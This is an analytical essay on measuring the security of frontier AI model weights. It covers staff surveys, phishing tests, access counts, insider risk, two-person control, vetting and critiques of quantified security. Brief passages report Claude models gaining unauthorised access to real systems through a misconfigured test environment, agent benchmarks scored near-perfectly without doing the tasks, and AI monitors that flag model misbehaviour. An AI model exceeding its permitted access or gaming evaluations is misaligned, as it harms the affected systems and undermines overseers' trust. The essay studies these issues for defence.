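The Human Aspects of Information Security Questionnaire, a well-known instrument for ordinary offices, has 63 statements about what employees know, think and do in seven areas, such as passwords, email and reporting incidents. Parsons, Calic, Pattinson and colleagues (2017) gave it to 112 university students who also took part in a laboratory phishing experiment. Students with higher scores did better at the phishing task. This is some evidence that the scores reflect behaviour, but the students knew they were being studied and may have acted differently than they otherwise would.

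Evidence from people's own computers is less encouraging. In *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* (2017), Wash, Rader and Fennell recorded the behaviour of 122 people for six weeks and compared it with their survey answers. Only a few behaviours correlated at all with what people reported, and most of those required a specific, regular action. People could not accurately report several important security behaviours, probably because they are rarely thinking about security when they use a computer.

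Even a real correlation may predict little about one person. If scores and conduct had a correlation of 0.3 and both followed bell curves, about 60% of the people with above-average scores would behave better than average, compared with 40% of those with below-average scores. A manager could use such a score to decide which department needs training, but not whom to trust with the weights.

These questionnaires were written to find carelessness, and an employee who plans to steal the weights has good reason to give the approved answers. The mean score would also hide a single thief, whose answers would not noticeably change it in a company of 2,000.

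### Phishing tests and reporting rates

Companies often use phishing tests instead of measuring culture directly. The security team sends staff a fake phishing message and counts how many click on the link. This measures behavior rather than opinions, but the click rate depends heavily on the message. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten such campaigns, sent to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system over eight months. 1.8% of employees clicked on a link to update an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about the company's vacation policy.

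A manager who has promised to lower the click rate on phishing tests can do so by choosing messages that are easier to spot. Staff can also lower the rate without becoming more careful, by warning each other in a group chat when the first test arrives. An auditor comparing two years or two companies needs to send the same messages, or at least messages of similar difficulty.

A low click rate is also limited reassurance, because an attacker may need only one click. If 200 employees receive a message and each has a 1.8% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is about 97%. The outcome then depends on the company's other controls and whether anyone raises the alarm.

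Reporting may therefore be the better measure. If an attacker writes to only five people and each has a 20% chance of reporting the message, the chance of at least one report is 67%. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed 14,733 employees of one company for 15 months and found that staff reports could reveal new phishing campaigns quickly. The training page that employees saw after failing a test did not make them more resistant to phishing.

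Outside a test, reporting figures are ambiguous because nobody knows how many incidents there were to report. Forty reports in a year could mean that staff reported 80% of 50 incidents or 10% of 400. A company that persuades its staff to report more incidents may look worse than a rival whose staff report few. If managers set a target for reports, staff can meet it by forwarding every unfamiliar email, which gives the security team more messages to check and no better warning. Tests avoid the problem of the unknown total because the team knows how many messages it sent. It can also record the share of staff who reported and the time until the first report.

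### Accounts of habits at AI companies

No leading AI developer appears to have published results from a security culture survey, so outsiders depend on anecdotes. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, had spoken to insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers for an investigation. Gladstone's founders described employees taking laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work, and people running experiments on AI models without proper supervision.

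A security official at one lab reportedly told an AI worker that Chinese theft was not a concern because no model resembling the lab's own had appeared in China. This was poor evidence that no theft had occurred, since a state that stole a model would have good reason to hide it. The remark suggests that the official misunderstood the threat, and a checklist of controls would probably not reveal such a misunderstanding.

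These accounts show that such habits existed somewhere, but not how common they were. Gladstone did not say which lab each story came from, to protect its sources, and the newspaper got the official's remark third-hand. People who are worried about security may be more willing to talk to investigators. Google DeepMind told the newspaper that it took security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. The report is two and a half years old, and at least some of the companies have since tightened their rules.

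### What access counts leave out

Access looks easier to measure than culture because computers keep lists of permissions. An auditor can count the people who may read the weights, the permissions that are always active, the requests that staff approved or refused, and the exceptions to each rule.

A useful measure of exposure is the number of people with access multiplied by how long each person has it. If 40 employees have standing access, their access totals 350,400 hours a year. If each of them instead requests two hours of access twice a week, the total falls to 8,320 hours, or 98% less. Anthropic (2026) described a change of this kind in plans published in October 2024 and kept on its policy page. Under those plans, access would be temporary and limited to the fewest permissions necessary, and each request would need a written justification and approval. The risk would probably fall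 by less than 98%, though, because an intruder who controls an employee's laptop can wait for the next approved session.

The official list is usually shorter than the list of people who could get in. Here is an invented developer, assuming that nobody appears twice:

| How they could reach the weights | People or accounts |
|---|---|
| Named on the access list | 12 |
| Inherit permission from a group they belong to | 45 |
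| Administrators who can grant themselves access | 8 |
| Automated accounts that run training or backups | 20 |
| Outside evaluators and cloud provider staff | 15 |
| Total | 100 |

If each account had an independent 0.5% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of at least one compromise would be 6% for the 12 accounts on the list and 39% for all 100. The developer could report an accurate figure for the listed accounts that left out most of the risk.

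Counting people also does not establish who is using their accounts. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes an August 2025 attack on Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer records at Salesforce. Attackers stole the digital tokens that Drift used to log in and copied large volumes of data. Their activity looked to each company's systems like that of an application the company had approved.

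Approval figures are hard to interpret too. If managers approved all 400 requests for access last year, the requests may all have been proper, or the managers may not have read them. Anthropic reported signs of careless approval in a related setting in its first risk report, published in February 2026. Its employees have to approve certain commands before the company's coding tool runs them, but this review appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. The company's explanation was that people stopped being careful because nearly all the commands were harmless.

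A developer can measure how well managers screen access requests by planting improper ones. If managers approve 15 out of 20, the approval step stops about a quarter of such requests, whatever the written policy requires. The managers must not know about the test in advance, and the planted requests need to look as plausible as those a real thief would make.

### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, are especially hard to count because they work for other organisations, on systems that the developer may not control. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how a third party's misconfigured test environment let Claude models reach the internet and gain unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Checking the developer's own access list would not have revealed the misconfiguration.

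Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote their framework for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, with support from Google. They drew on three workshops and consultations, involving 39 experts in all. Their Access–Risk Matrix sets types of access against types of risk and rates most of the combinations. A rating is high if the access is a main means of carrying out the attack, medium if it meaningfully helps, and low if its contribution is indirect or limited. These are the ratings for the three risks closest to weight theft, with a dash where the matrix gives none:

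| Type of access | Model theft | Stolen credentials | Access that outlives its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model questions | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Medium | High |
| Settings and system prompts | – | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | – |
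| Connected tools and software | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | High | High |

The matrix is useful for deciding what to protect when an evaluator asks for access. For example, it shows that someone who can only query the model could still help to imitate it by collecting its answers. It also lists leftover access as a separate risk, which is easy to overlook once a project has ended.

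The ratings are a poor basis for a score, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They describe how much a type of access would help an attacker, but don't account for the developer's controls or the number of people with access. A developer with three evaluators gets the same ratings as one with 300. Some of the gaps in the matrix are also debatable. It has no credential rating for connected tools, although another table in the report lists login tokens among the data such access can expose and names stolen credentials as a risk.

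Several of the proposed controls would produce better numbers than the matrix does. For example, the researchers recommend that evaluators' credentials expire automatically and that developers look for dormant accounts. An auditor could try the credentials from every evaluation that ended in the past year and report how many still work.

### The dispute over Anthropic's insider exception

Any count of insiders depends on who is defined as one. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, which it applies to its more capable models, is meant to protect the weights against most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies. The standard originally named only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" as an exception. On 14 May 2025, about a week before announcing that the standard was in effect, Anthropic widened the exception to all "sophisticated insiders" and all insiders working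 for a state, a revision it called minor.

"Sophisticated" here describes any insider who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The term refers to access, not skill, so an engineer with no experience of crime would qualify.

AI Lab Watch called the exception dubious, because it probably covers many people and many attackers can hack an insider. It also presumed that Anthropic had changed the standard because it could not meet the old version. The argument about hacking has some support, since RAND's experts gave criminal groups the highest score for tricking staff, at least at a company with basic security. But a hacker using an employee's account is easier to stop than the employee. Some of Anthropic's measures can stop a hacker who has an employee's password, though they do little against the employee. It requires hardware keys and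 company-managed devices, and rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations.

A later dispute showed how much the definition matters. Habryka's *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argued that executives at the cloud companies hosting Anthropic's models could access the machines, and that nobody would normally call those executives insiders. (The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the standard.) Readers Habryka consulted thought the exception covered 50 to 100 people, but Habryka estimated 2,000 to 3,000 on the reading that Anthropic staff seemed to favour.

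An Anthropic employee replied that people outside the company would be a minority of those covered, and doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights. The employee had understood the exception to mean people with such authorisation, and did not know why the policy referred to access to systems instead. So even people close to the policy read it differently. If each person independently had a 0.1% chance of becoming a thief in a given year, the chance of at least one thief would be 7% in a group of 75 and 92% in a group of 2,500.

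In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still placed sophisticated insiders outside the standard and said that defending against them would take more investment than it had yet made. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company goes further in its recommendations for the industry, advising developers to protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

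### Why a sequence model fails against insiders

The models of physical intrusion assume that barriers slow the thief and that sensors detect unusual activity. Neither assumption holds for an employee who is allowed to be there. In the hypothetical data centre with guards five minutes away, the probability of interrupting an outsider, P_I, was 0.86. A technician with a badge passes the fence, doors and rack without raising an alarm. If only the exit sensor can still detect the theft, with probability 0.3, P_I falls to about 0.001, because the technician needs just one more minute to leave.

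This reverses the earlier advice about where to spend money. A better exit sensor made no difference against the outsider, but the exit is the first place where the technician's theft looks different from normal work. If a search there detected 90% of stolen drives and a locked double door then held the thief for ten minutes on average, P_I would rise to about 0.80.

Stealing weights may look no different on a network from normal work, because engineers copy weights between machines as part of their jobs. If there were 10,000 legitimate transfers a year and one theft, a monitor that flags 90% of thefts and 1% of normal transfers would raise about 100 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. A security team could investigate every alarm, at about two a week, but it might well come to expect each one to be harmless.

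Monitoring can produce a large number of alerts. At Anthropic, an AI system that checks the work of the company's coding tool for misbehaviour by the model, rather than by staff, flags about 10,000 cases a week. Other AI systems filter and summarise these, and a researcher reads about 20 full transcripts. A small minority of employees opted out, for example because they handled user data that the monitor could not yet protect. Monitoring staff would raise the same privacy problem.

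An egress cap works better against insiders than most defences because it slows an authorised employee as much as a hacker. It fails if the employee can raise the cap or physically remove a drive containing the weights.

Joshi and colleagues tried to include culture in a model of insiders. In the model, the organisation chooses its defences, the insider decides whether and how to attack, and the organisation then responds. One version also covers whether anyone identifies the insider. This matters because an organisation may discover a leak without learning who was responsible, leaving the thief free to try again.

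The researchers point out that security measures can change the culture. Staff who feel distrusted may ignore the rules or find ways round them. In an invented example, an employee has a 2% chance of attempting a theft and a 50% chance of succeeding if they try, which makes the risk 1%. Intrusive monitoring cuts the chance of success to 40%, but resentment raises the chance of an attempt to 3%. The risk is now 1.2%, so the monitoring has made theft more likely, even though it would have earned points in an audit.

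There is little evidence to replace these invented figures. Joshi and colleagues note that data on insiders are scarce, especially in computer security. The model makes an analyst's assumptions about culture explicit, but the analyst cannot directly convert a survey score into the chance of an attempt.

### Two-person control and common causes

Because nobody can reliably identify a disloyal employee, developers use two-person control, so that no custodian of the weights can export them alone.

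A single event can compromise both custodians. A hacker might break into the system that handles both approvals, or one manager might put pressure on both people. The chance that both are compromised can therefore be higher than it would be if they were independent. With an invented 0.02 chance for each custodian, independence would give 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004.

Reliability engineers handle such common causes by splitting each failure probability in two. If a tenth of compromises strike both custodians together, the shared part is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, and each custodian's separate part is 0.018. The chance that both are compromised is then about:

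0.002 + 0.018² ≈ 0.0023

This is nearly six times the figure for independent custodians, and almost all of it comes from the shared part. A third custodian would barely help if the same events could affect all three, because the total could not fall below 0.002. Giving the custodians different managers, different devices and separate approval systems would help more. Shared loyalties are harder to eliminate. In 1984, two bodyguards of India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, assassinated her together.

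Carelessness can do more damage than conspiracy. These are the results for the same pair under different assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance that a theft gets through |
|---|---|
| Either custodian can act alone | 0.040 |
| Both must approve; compromises are independent | 0.0004 |
| Both must approve; a tenth of compromises strike both | 0.0023 |
| Both must approve; an honest custodian passes half of improper requests | 0.020 |

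In the last row, the rule only halves the risk, even though compromises are independent. Planted requests would reveal this weakness, but checking that the software requires two approvals would not.

The risk also grows with the number of people who can approve an export. If any two of 50 custodians can approve one, the chance that at least two of them are compromised is 26%, even when compromises are independent. A state that had recruited two custodians could tell them to work together. If software picked the second approver at random, a compromised custodian would usually get an honest partner, but the company would also have to notice people who kept resubmitting a refused request. NIST's guidance suggests rotating approval duties to reduce collusion.

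The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* applies the same idea to buildings by requiring two authorised people to be present in a Red Zone at all times. The draft's technical options for approvals include splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone, which is stronger than a rule that an administrator could switch off.

### Staff vetting in the SL5 draft

Two-person control works better if each person is less likely to be compromised in the first place. The draft assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access it gives to protected models and critical infrastructure:

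| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Ordinary company access; background disclosure form; confidentiality agreement; new screening every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | Similar agreements to SenL-1; periodic criminal record checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the employee and referees; notice of travel; acceptance of two-person rules |
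| SenL-5 | Custodians of the weights; intensive monitoring; restrictions after leaving; new screening every 13 months |

Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Everyone else, including suppliers and staff at SenL-4, needs a SenL-5 employee beside them throughout.

An auditor can count how many employees have completed each screening step, but this does not show how well the steps identify spies. The company never learns whether the people it rejected would have stolen anything, and it may never catch an agent it hired. Even with repeated screening, someone recruited by a foreign service at a random moment would go six and a half months, on average, before the next SenL-5 screening, so the company depends on monitoring in between.

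The draft calls private vetting "inherently limited". The draft's disclosure form copies the one for US security clearances, but a company can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use. The Task Force has not settled how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring California and Illinois allow.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) explains that an employer in California that hires another firm to investigate someone must disclose the nature of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. These rules protect job applicants from unfair decisions, but they could also show a foreign agent what the company suspects. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum included vetting in the help that US agencies could offer AI companies. The government could keep sensitive information to itself and send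 the company only a recommendation about access.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly found that the highest levels of protection for algorithmic insights might require government support. But government vetting can miss spies. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow.

Strict vetting can also exclude people a developer needs. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. It recommends matching the depth of vetting to the harm a person's access could cause, with the closest scrutiny for the few who could move raw weights. This also makes vetting more manageable, but only if the developer knows everyone who could move the weights, including those with inherited permissions.

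### Three ways to handle what cannot be scored

Leaving security culture and insiders out of a score implies that they do not matter, but an assessor who invents a number for them gives the false impression that somebody has measured them. There are at least three other ways to treat these factors in an assessment.

The simplest way to report findings that are hard to score is to put a written judgement beside the score. An assessor might write that engineers regularly approve each other's requests without reading them, and that two people described being discouraged from reporting a problem. This method keeps detail that a number would lose, and suits culture best. But readers tend to remember the number, and an assessor paid by the company may soften the wording. The judgement is more useful if the assessor gives the evidence for it and says what would change their mind.

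A range of values works better for a probability model. Suppose a developer's estimated yearly chance of theft is 0.5% by outsiders and between 0.1% and 5% by insiders. The total is roughly 0.6% to 5.5%. Halving the outsider risk would lower the upper end only to about 5.3%, so the developer should probably learn more about its insider risk before spending more on defenses against outsiders. However, a regulator may not be able to tell from a range this wide whether the developer is safe enough.

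The third option is to set a minimum condition that high scores elsewhere cannot offset, as the Defense Department's certification programme does. For example, an assessor could fail any developer where one person can export the weights alone. This option is best for access control because an assessor can define the condition precisely and test it by attempting an export with one approval, trying expired credentials and planting improper requests.

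A minimum score would work badly as a certification requirement for security culture. If a developer needed an average of four out of five on a staff survey to keep its certificate, managers would have a strong reason to coach employees, and employees would know which answers protected their jobs. The assessor could instead require the company to run an anonymous survey, give staff a way to report problems to someone outside their own management, and show what it did about the reports. These requirements would make a bad culture harder to hide, though they would not establish that the culture was good.

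## Where the methods disagree, and whether security can be quantified

A scored audit and a sequence model can reach opposite conclusions about the same building, because they answer different questions. Some researchers doubt that either can measure security at all. This table compares the two methods with the three main sources of evidence for their numbers:

| Method | Question it answers | What it needs | What it misses | How a developer could game it |
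|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored audit | Are the listed controls in place? | A list of controls, a rating scale, evidence for each rating | Whether the controls work together in time | Write more documents; fix only the systems the auditor samples |
| Sequence model | Would responders stop this attacker on this path? | A map of paths; detection chances, delays and response times | Paths nobody drew | Leave out a path; assume a weak attacker |
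| Expert estimates | How likely do informed people think an attack is to succeed? | Suitable experts and precise questions | Techniques the experts do not know | Choose experts who already agree |
| Drills and red-team tests | Can these testers get in, and how fast do staff react? | Skilled testers, time, a realistic target | Attackers better than the testers | Narrow the test or warn staff |
| Incident records | How often have known thefts happened? | Logs and honest reports | Thefts that nobody noticed or disclosed | Keep short logs; report little |

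A developer that draws its own map can easily game a sequence model. In the invented data centre, P_I (the chance that guards interrupt the thief) was 0.73 on the path through the loading bay and 0.86 through the emergency exit. If those were the two weakest paths, an analyst who left out the loading bay would raise the site's result from 0.73 to 0.86 without changing the building. An outside auditor who drew a separate map from the building plans would probably notice the omission.

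### One data centre, two verdicts

Suppose an auditor checks 50 equally weighted controls at that data centre. One of them is a procedure for responding to alarms. The procedure exists, the guards know it, and the site meets 48 of the 50, so it scores 96%.

The checklist does not cover guard response time, so the audit score is 96% whether the guards take 5 minutes or 15. On the emergency-exit path, P_I is 0.86 if they take 5 minutes and 0.05 if they take 15. A developer that wanted a P_I of at least 0.80 on this path would accept the first result and reject the second.

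Rewriting the item to require a 5-minute response would only partly solve the problem. The auditor would correctly fail the slow guards, but would also fail a site whose barriers are strong enough to make up for slow guards.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose the developer improves the site until every path on its map has a P_I of at least 0.95. An auditor checking a control that requires an inventory of every copy of the weights then compares the inventory with the backup logs and finds a copy that an engineer made for a test eight months ago.

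The copy is on a server in an ordinary office, behind a door whose alarm detects half of intruders. Once through the door, a thief needs three minutes to unplug the server and leave, but the guards take five to arrive. P_I on this path is about 0.06, and since the developer is only as secure as its weakest path, that is its true result instead of 0.95.

Failing one more control lowers the audit score only from 96% to 94%. A manager who read only the totals would see 0.95 and 94% and conclude that the weights were safe. The useful result is the finding itself, which the analyst can add to the map, so it makes sense to search for stray copies before calculating any paths.

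### Verendel's survey of security metrics

Both mistakes in this example are easy to correct once noticed. A more basic objection is that researchers have rarely checked whether security numbers match what happens in practice. Verendel's *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) surveyed much of the research published between 1981 and 2008, and classified each method by what it measured, what it assumed and how it had been validated. It found that researchers had borrowed techniques from computer science, economics and reliability theory, but that the validity of most methods was still "strikingly unclear".

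"Weak" here means unproven, since Verendel did not reject the idea of measuring security. The criticism applies to weight theft. A P_I of 0.86 implies that guards would interrupt about 86 thefts out of 100, but nobody stages 100 realistic thefts to test this.

The security writer Adam Shostack thought the hypothesis was too broad. In *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, he pointed out that nobody can represent health "correctly" with numbers either, but doctors can usefully measure many aspects of it. A narrower claim would be easier to test, for example that measurement can make confidentiality "less bad".

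A reader who had attended the workshop where Verendel presented the survey replied that the field would lack direction until someone named an experiment that could prove quantified security wrong. Another reader had asked researchers why they did not test their models. Some said they had to use methods their field already accepted, and others said they left the testing to someone else.

Narrow predictions about weight security can be tested. If an analyst predicts that a red team will take longer to reach the weights under one network design than under another, a few attempts on each could prove the analyst wrong. Experts' predictions of attack success at the Baltic Cyber Shield exercise were tested in this way and did badly. Verendel's criticism therefore applies most strongly to overall scores and network probabilities, and much less to a door alarm, which a tester can try 300 times.

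### Attackers who learn from the defender

A pump does not choose when to fail, so engineers can estimate its chance of failure from past records. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that this approach generally does not work for attackers, who gather information before they act. They criticise a formula that other analysts had defended for terrorism:

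risk = probability of attack × probability of success × consequence

One problem is that the attacker may know the defender's estimates. Suppose experts rank five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who has seen the ranking might avoid the first two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the last two, because they will probably fail. The attacker would then choose the third, and the two attacks that the experts considered most likely would not happen.

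Attackers can also wait for a good opportunity. Suppose an attempt to steal weights has an 80% chance of succeeding on the 5% of days when the developer has an unpatched flaw, and a 5% chance on other days. A thief who tries on a random day succeeds about 9% of the time, but one who waits for a flaw succeeds 80% of the time. The developer's defences are the same in both cases, so a probability of success means little unless the analyst states how patient the attacker is.

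In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which would cut its deaths to 100,000, or lightly for both, which would cut deaths to 200,000 whichever plan the attacker chose.

The formula predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender should prepare heavily for B. But the attacker may be able to learn in advance whether a plan will work. These are the expected deaths in three of the cases that Brown and Cox describe:

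| What the attacker can learn beforehand | Defender prepares heavily for B | Defender prepares lightly for both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who does not know which case applies can limit the worst outcome by preparing for both. Brown and Cox recommend this method, called robust optimisation. Their example is relevant to weight theft because a hacker can test an exploit in private before using it.

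Barry Ezell objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot account for facts that only the attacker knows. They also cited research in which experts' predictions of the actions of nations, combatants and political leaders were slightly less useful than random guesses.

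A US National Academies committee reached a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons sites after Congress asked for advice on risk-based security there. The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011) advised against using probabilistic risk assessment to design the sites' security "at this time", mainly because nobody has a comprehensive basis for listing an adversary's possible strategies or estimating their chances of success. An earlier National Academies review, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, similarly found that probability trees alone were not enough to model terrorism.

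The nuclear committee still wanted sites to use some of the same techniques to understand their weaknesses. It also recommended tracking what information an adversary could obtain and using creative methods to invent new attack scenarios. An AI developer could ask, for example, what a former employee knows about the guards' routine, or what a supplier could learn from the building plans.

Sequence models avoid part of the problem because P_I is calculated assuming that a thief takes a given path, so the analyst does not have to predict whether anyone will try. Judging the site by its weakest path also resembles robust optimisation, because it assumes that the thief will pick the path that is worst for the defender. This approach fails if the thief knows of a path or a way to bypass a sensor that the analyst does not. The criticism applies more strongly to the yearly chance of theft, which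 depends on how many attackers try and when.

### The argument that AI has no security meter

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a donor-funded research group, makes a related case about AI in *No Security Meter for AI* (2026). The paper compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when companies relied heavily on penetration tests, in which hired hackers try to break in. In BIML's announcement of the paper (2026), co-author Gary McGraw called such a test a "badness-ometer". Finding a flaw shows that the system is bad, but a test that finds none doesn't show how good the system is.

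McGraw considers benchmark scores even worse. Once a benchmark is public, its contents can contaminate later results, and it may measure only a narrow skill. BIML cites researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who found it was possible to get near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents without completing a single task.

Benchmarks may also measure the wrong thing, as McGraw argued in Fortune (2026). A model can be very good at security tasks, such as finding software flaws, and still be insecure itself.

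Most of this evidence concerns the security of AI models and their training data, so we can infer little from it about how well a developer guards its weight files. An auditor can test that without a benchmark, for example by trying to export a file with only one approval. But the criticism of penetration tests does apply to weight security. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage hopes companies will become highly confident that weights cannot leave a data centre without several people's approval, and will check this repeatedly with well-funded penetration tests.

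A failed attack is useful evidence if the team was capable and had plenty of time, as in the earlier example of a hidden flaw. McGraw's description is too pessimistic because it would make such checks almost worthless when they find nothing.

BIML recommends good process instead of a security meter. Software companies moved from penetration testing to reviewing code and designs, and then to tracking which security practices each organisation follows. BIML wants AI companies to do something similar. One of its priorities is to identify which of these practices reliably reduce risk, which suggests that nobody yet knows, so a checklist of good processes also needs validation.

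### Choosing between options with unreliable numbers

A number can be inaccurate and still help someone choose. Suppose the developer of the invented data centre can afford either a fence sensor that detects 90% of intruders instead of 50%, or a barrier that adds 180 seconds of delay at the rack. These are the values of P_I if the guards are faster or slower than the analyst thinks:

| Mean response | No change | Better fence sensor | More delay at the rack |
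|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0.99 | Over 0.99 | Over 0.99 |
| 5 minutes | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 7 minutes | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.86 |

The developer can choose the rack barrier without knowing exactly how fast the guards respond. The two options are about equally good if the guards take 3 minutes, and the barrier is clearly better if they take longer. An error in the response time affects both options, so it changes their ranking less than their values.

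An error that affects only one option can reverse a ranking. If thieves have a tool that opens the new barrier in seconds, the fence sensor becomes the better purchase. The ranking can also reverse in Brown and Cox's example, where preparing heavily for B is best only if the attacker can learn nothing useful. A ranking is therefore more trustworthy if the analyst has checked it against attackers with different tools and knowledge.

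Even a decision made without a calculation implies an estimate of how much a security measure would reduce the chance of theft. If a developer rejects a $5 million barrier against a $1 billion loss purely because of the cost, it is acting as if the barrier would lower that chance by less than 0.5 percentage points. Brown and Cox do not oppose calculation. They wrote that the usefulness of risk assessment depends on how analysts do it, and their own proposal requires more modelling than the formula they reject.

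### How wrong an input must be to reverse the decision

Sensitivity analysis shows which uncertain inputs matter to a decision. Suppose the developer has fixed the loading bay, so the emergency-exit path is now the weakest. The developer will move the weights in if P_I, the probability of interrupting an intruder on that path, is at least 0.80. EASI, the formula for physical break-ins, gives 0.86 if guards arrive in 5 minutes.

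Each row of this table shows the value at which one input, changed alone, lowers P_I to 0.80. The standard deviations stay the same except in the row for the spread.

| Input | Estimate | Value that brings P_I down to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Guards' mean response time | 300 seconds | 332 seconds |
| Delay at the rack | 180 seconds | 148 seconds |
| Delay at the data hall | 120 seconds | 87 seconds |
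| Delay at the building | 90 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Standard deviation of all times | 30% of the mean | About 40% of the mean |
| Chance that an alarm reaches the guards | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Detection at the building | 0.7 | 0.23 |
| Detection at the data hall | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| Detection at the fence | 0.5 | None; P_I is 0.81 with no sensor at all |

The decision depends much more on time than on any one sensor. It would reverse if the guards took just over half a minute longer than estimated, but the site would still narrowly pass if the fence sensor were broken. The developer should therefore spend its testing budget on drills first. After the ten drills in the earlier example, the guards' true average could still have been as high as 364 seconds. Forty drills lowered that limit to 329 seconds, which is just enough to support the decision if the other inputs are right.

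Drills and repeated tests of the barriers would also replace the assumed spread of 30% with a measured one.

Changing one input at a time can make a decision look safer than it is. If every delay were 5% shorter, the guards 5% slower and every sensor 5% less likely to detect the thief, P_I would be 0.78. None of these changes alone would reverse the decision.

The structure of the model can matter as much as its inputs. EASI assumes that each alarm has a separate chance of reaching the guards, and the site passes if that chance is at least 75%. If a single radio fault would instead block every alarm during an attack, the radio must work about 92% of the time for the site to pass.

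The developer can be much more confident in rejecting the site with 15-minute guards, even if it does not trust the exact figure of 0.05. For P_I to reach 0.80, the guards would have to arrive in about five and a half minutes, or every barrier would have to hold about 2.75 times as long.

Sensitivity analysis cannot test an input that the model omits. The table has no row for the forgotten copy in the office, and accounting for that copy would reverse the decision even if every estimate in the table were correct.

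### Comparing designs and certifying a company

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. Developers could test their adversary-sequence models by recording, before each red-team test, which route they expect the team to take and how long they expect it to need, then comparing these predictions with the results. If several companies pooled their results, researchers could also see whether companies with higher audit scores were harder to break into. This would answer much of Verendel's criticism, though perhaps not for attacks by the strongest states, whose methods a hired team may not know.

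Other disputes concern how people use the numbers. BIML accepts benchmarks for comparing models on specific tasks but says nobody should treat the scores as security ratings. The use of P_I should be limited in a similar way. A developer choosing between the fence sensor and the rack barrier only needs to know which is better, but someone certifying that the company is safe needs the value itself to be right on every path, including paths that only the attacker knows about.

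A model also cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. The developer in the example chose 0.80, but nothing in EASI justifies choosing it over 0.70 or 0.95. For nuclear weapons sites, the National Research Council assigned this decision to the government and said that it inevitably involves nontechnical considerations.

Brundage suggests aiming instead to make stealing a model cost much more than recreating it. That replaces a probability with a comparison of costs, but someone still has to estimate what a theft would cost a state that may already have the tools.

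Even a valid number can lead to a bad decision if people misunderstand it. Verendel's *Some Problems in Quantified Security* cites experiments in which people did not always handle numerical information rationally, and uses theory and calculations to explore how this might affect security decisions. A board that reads "P_I = 0.86" may take it as the chance that the weights are safe this year, when it is the chance of stopping one kind of thief on one path. An assessor could make this mistake less likely by stating the attacker and the path beside the number, along with what would reverse the verdict, as in "passes unless the guards take longer than 5 minutes 32 seconds".
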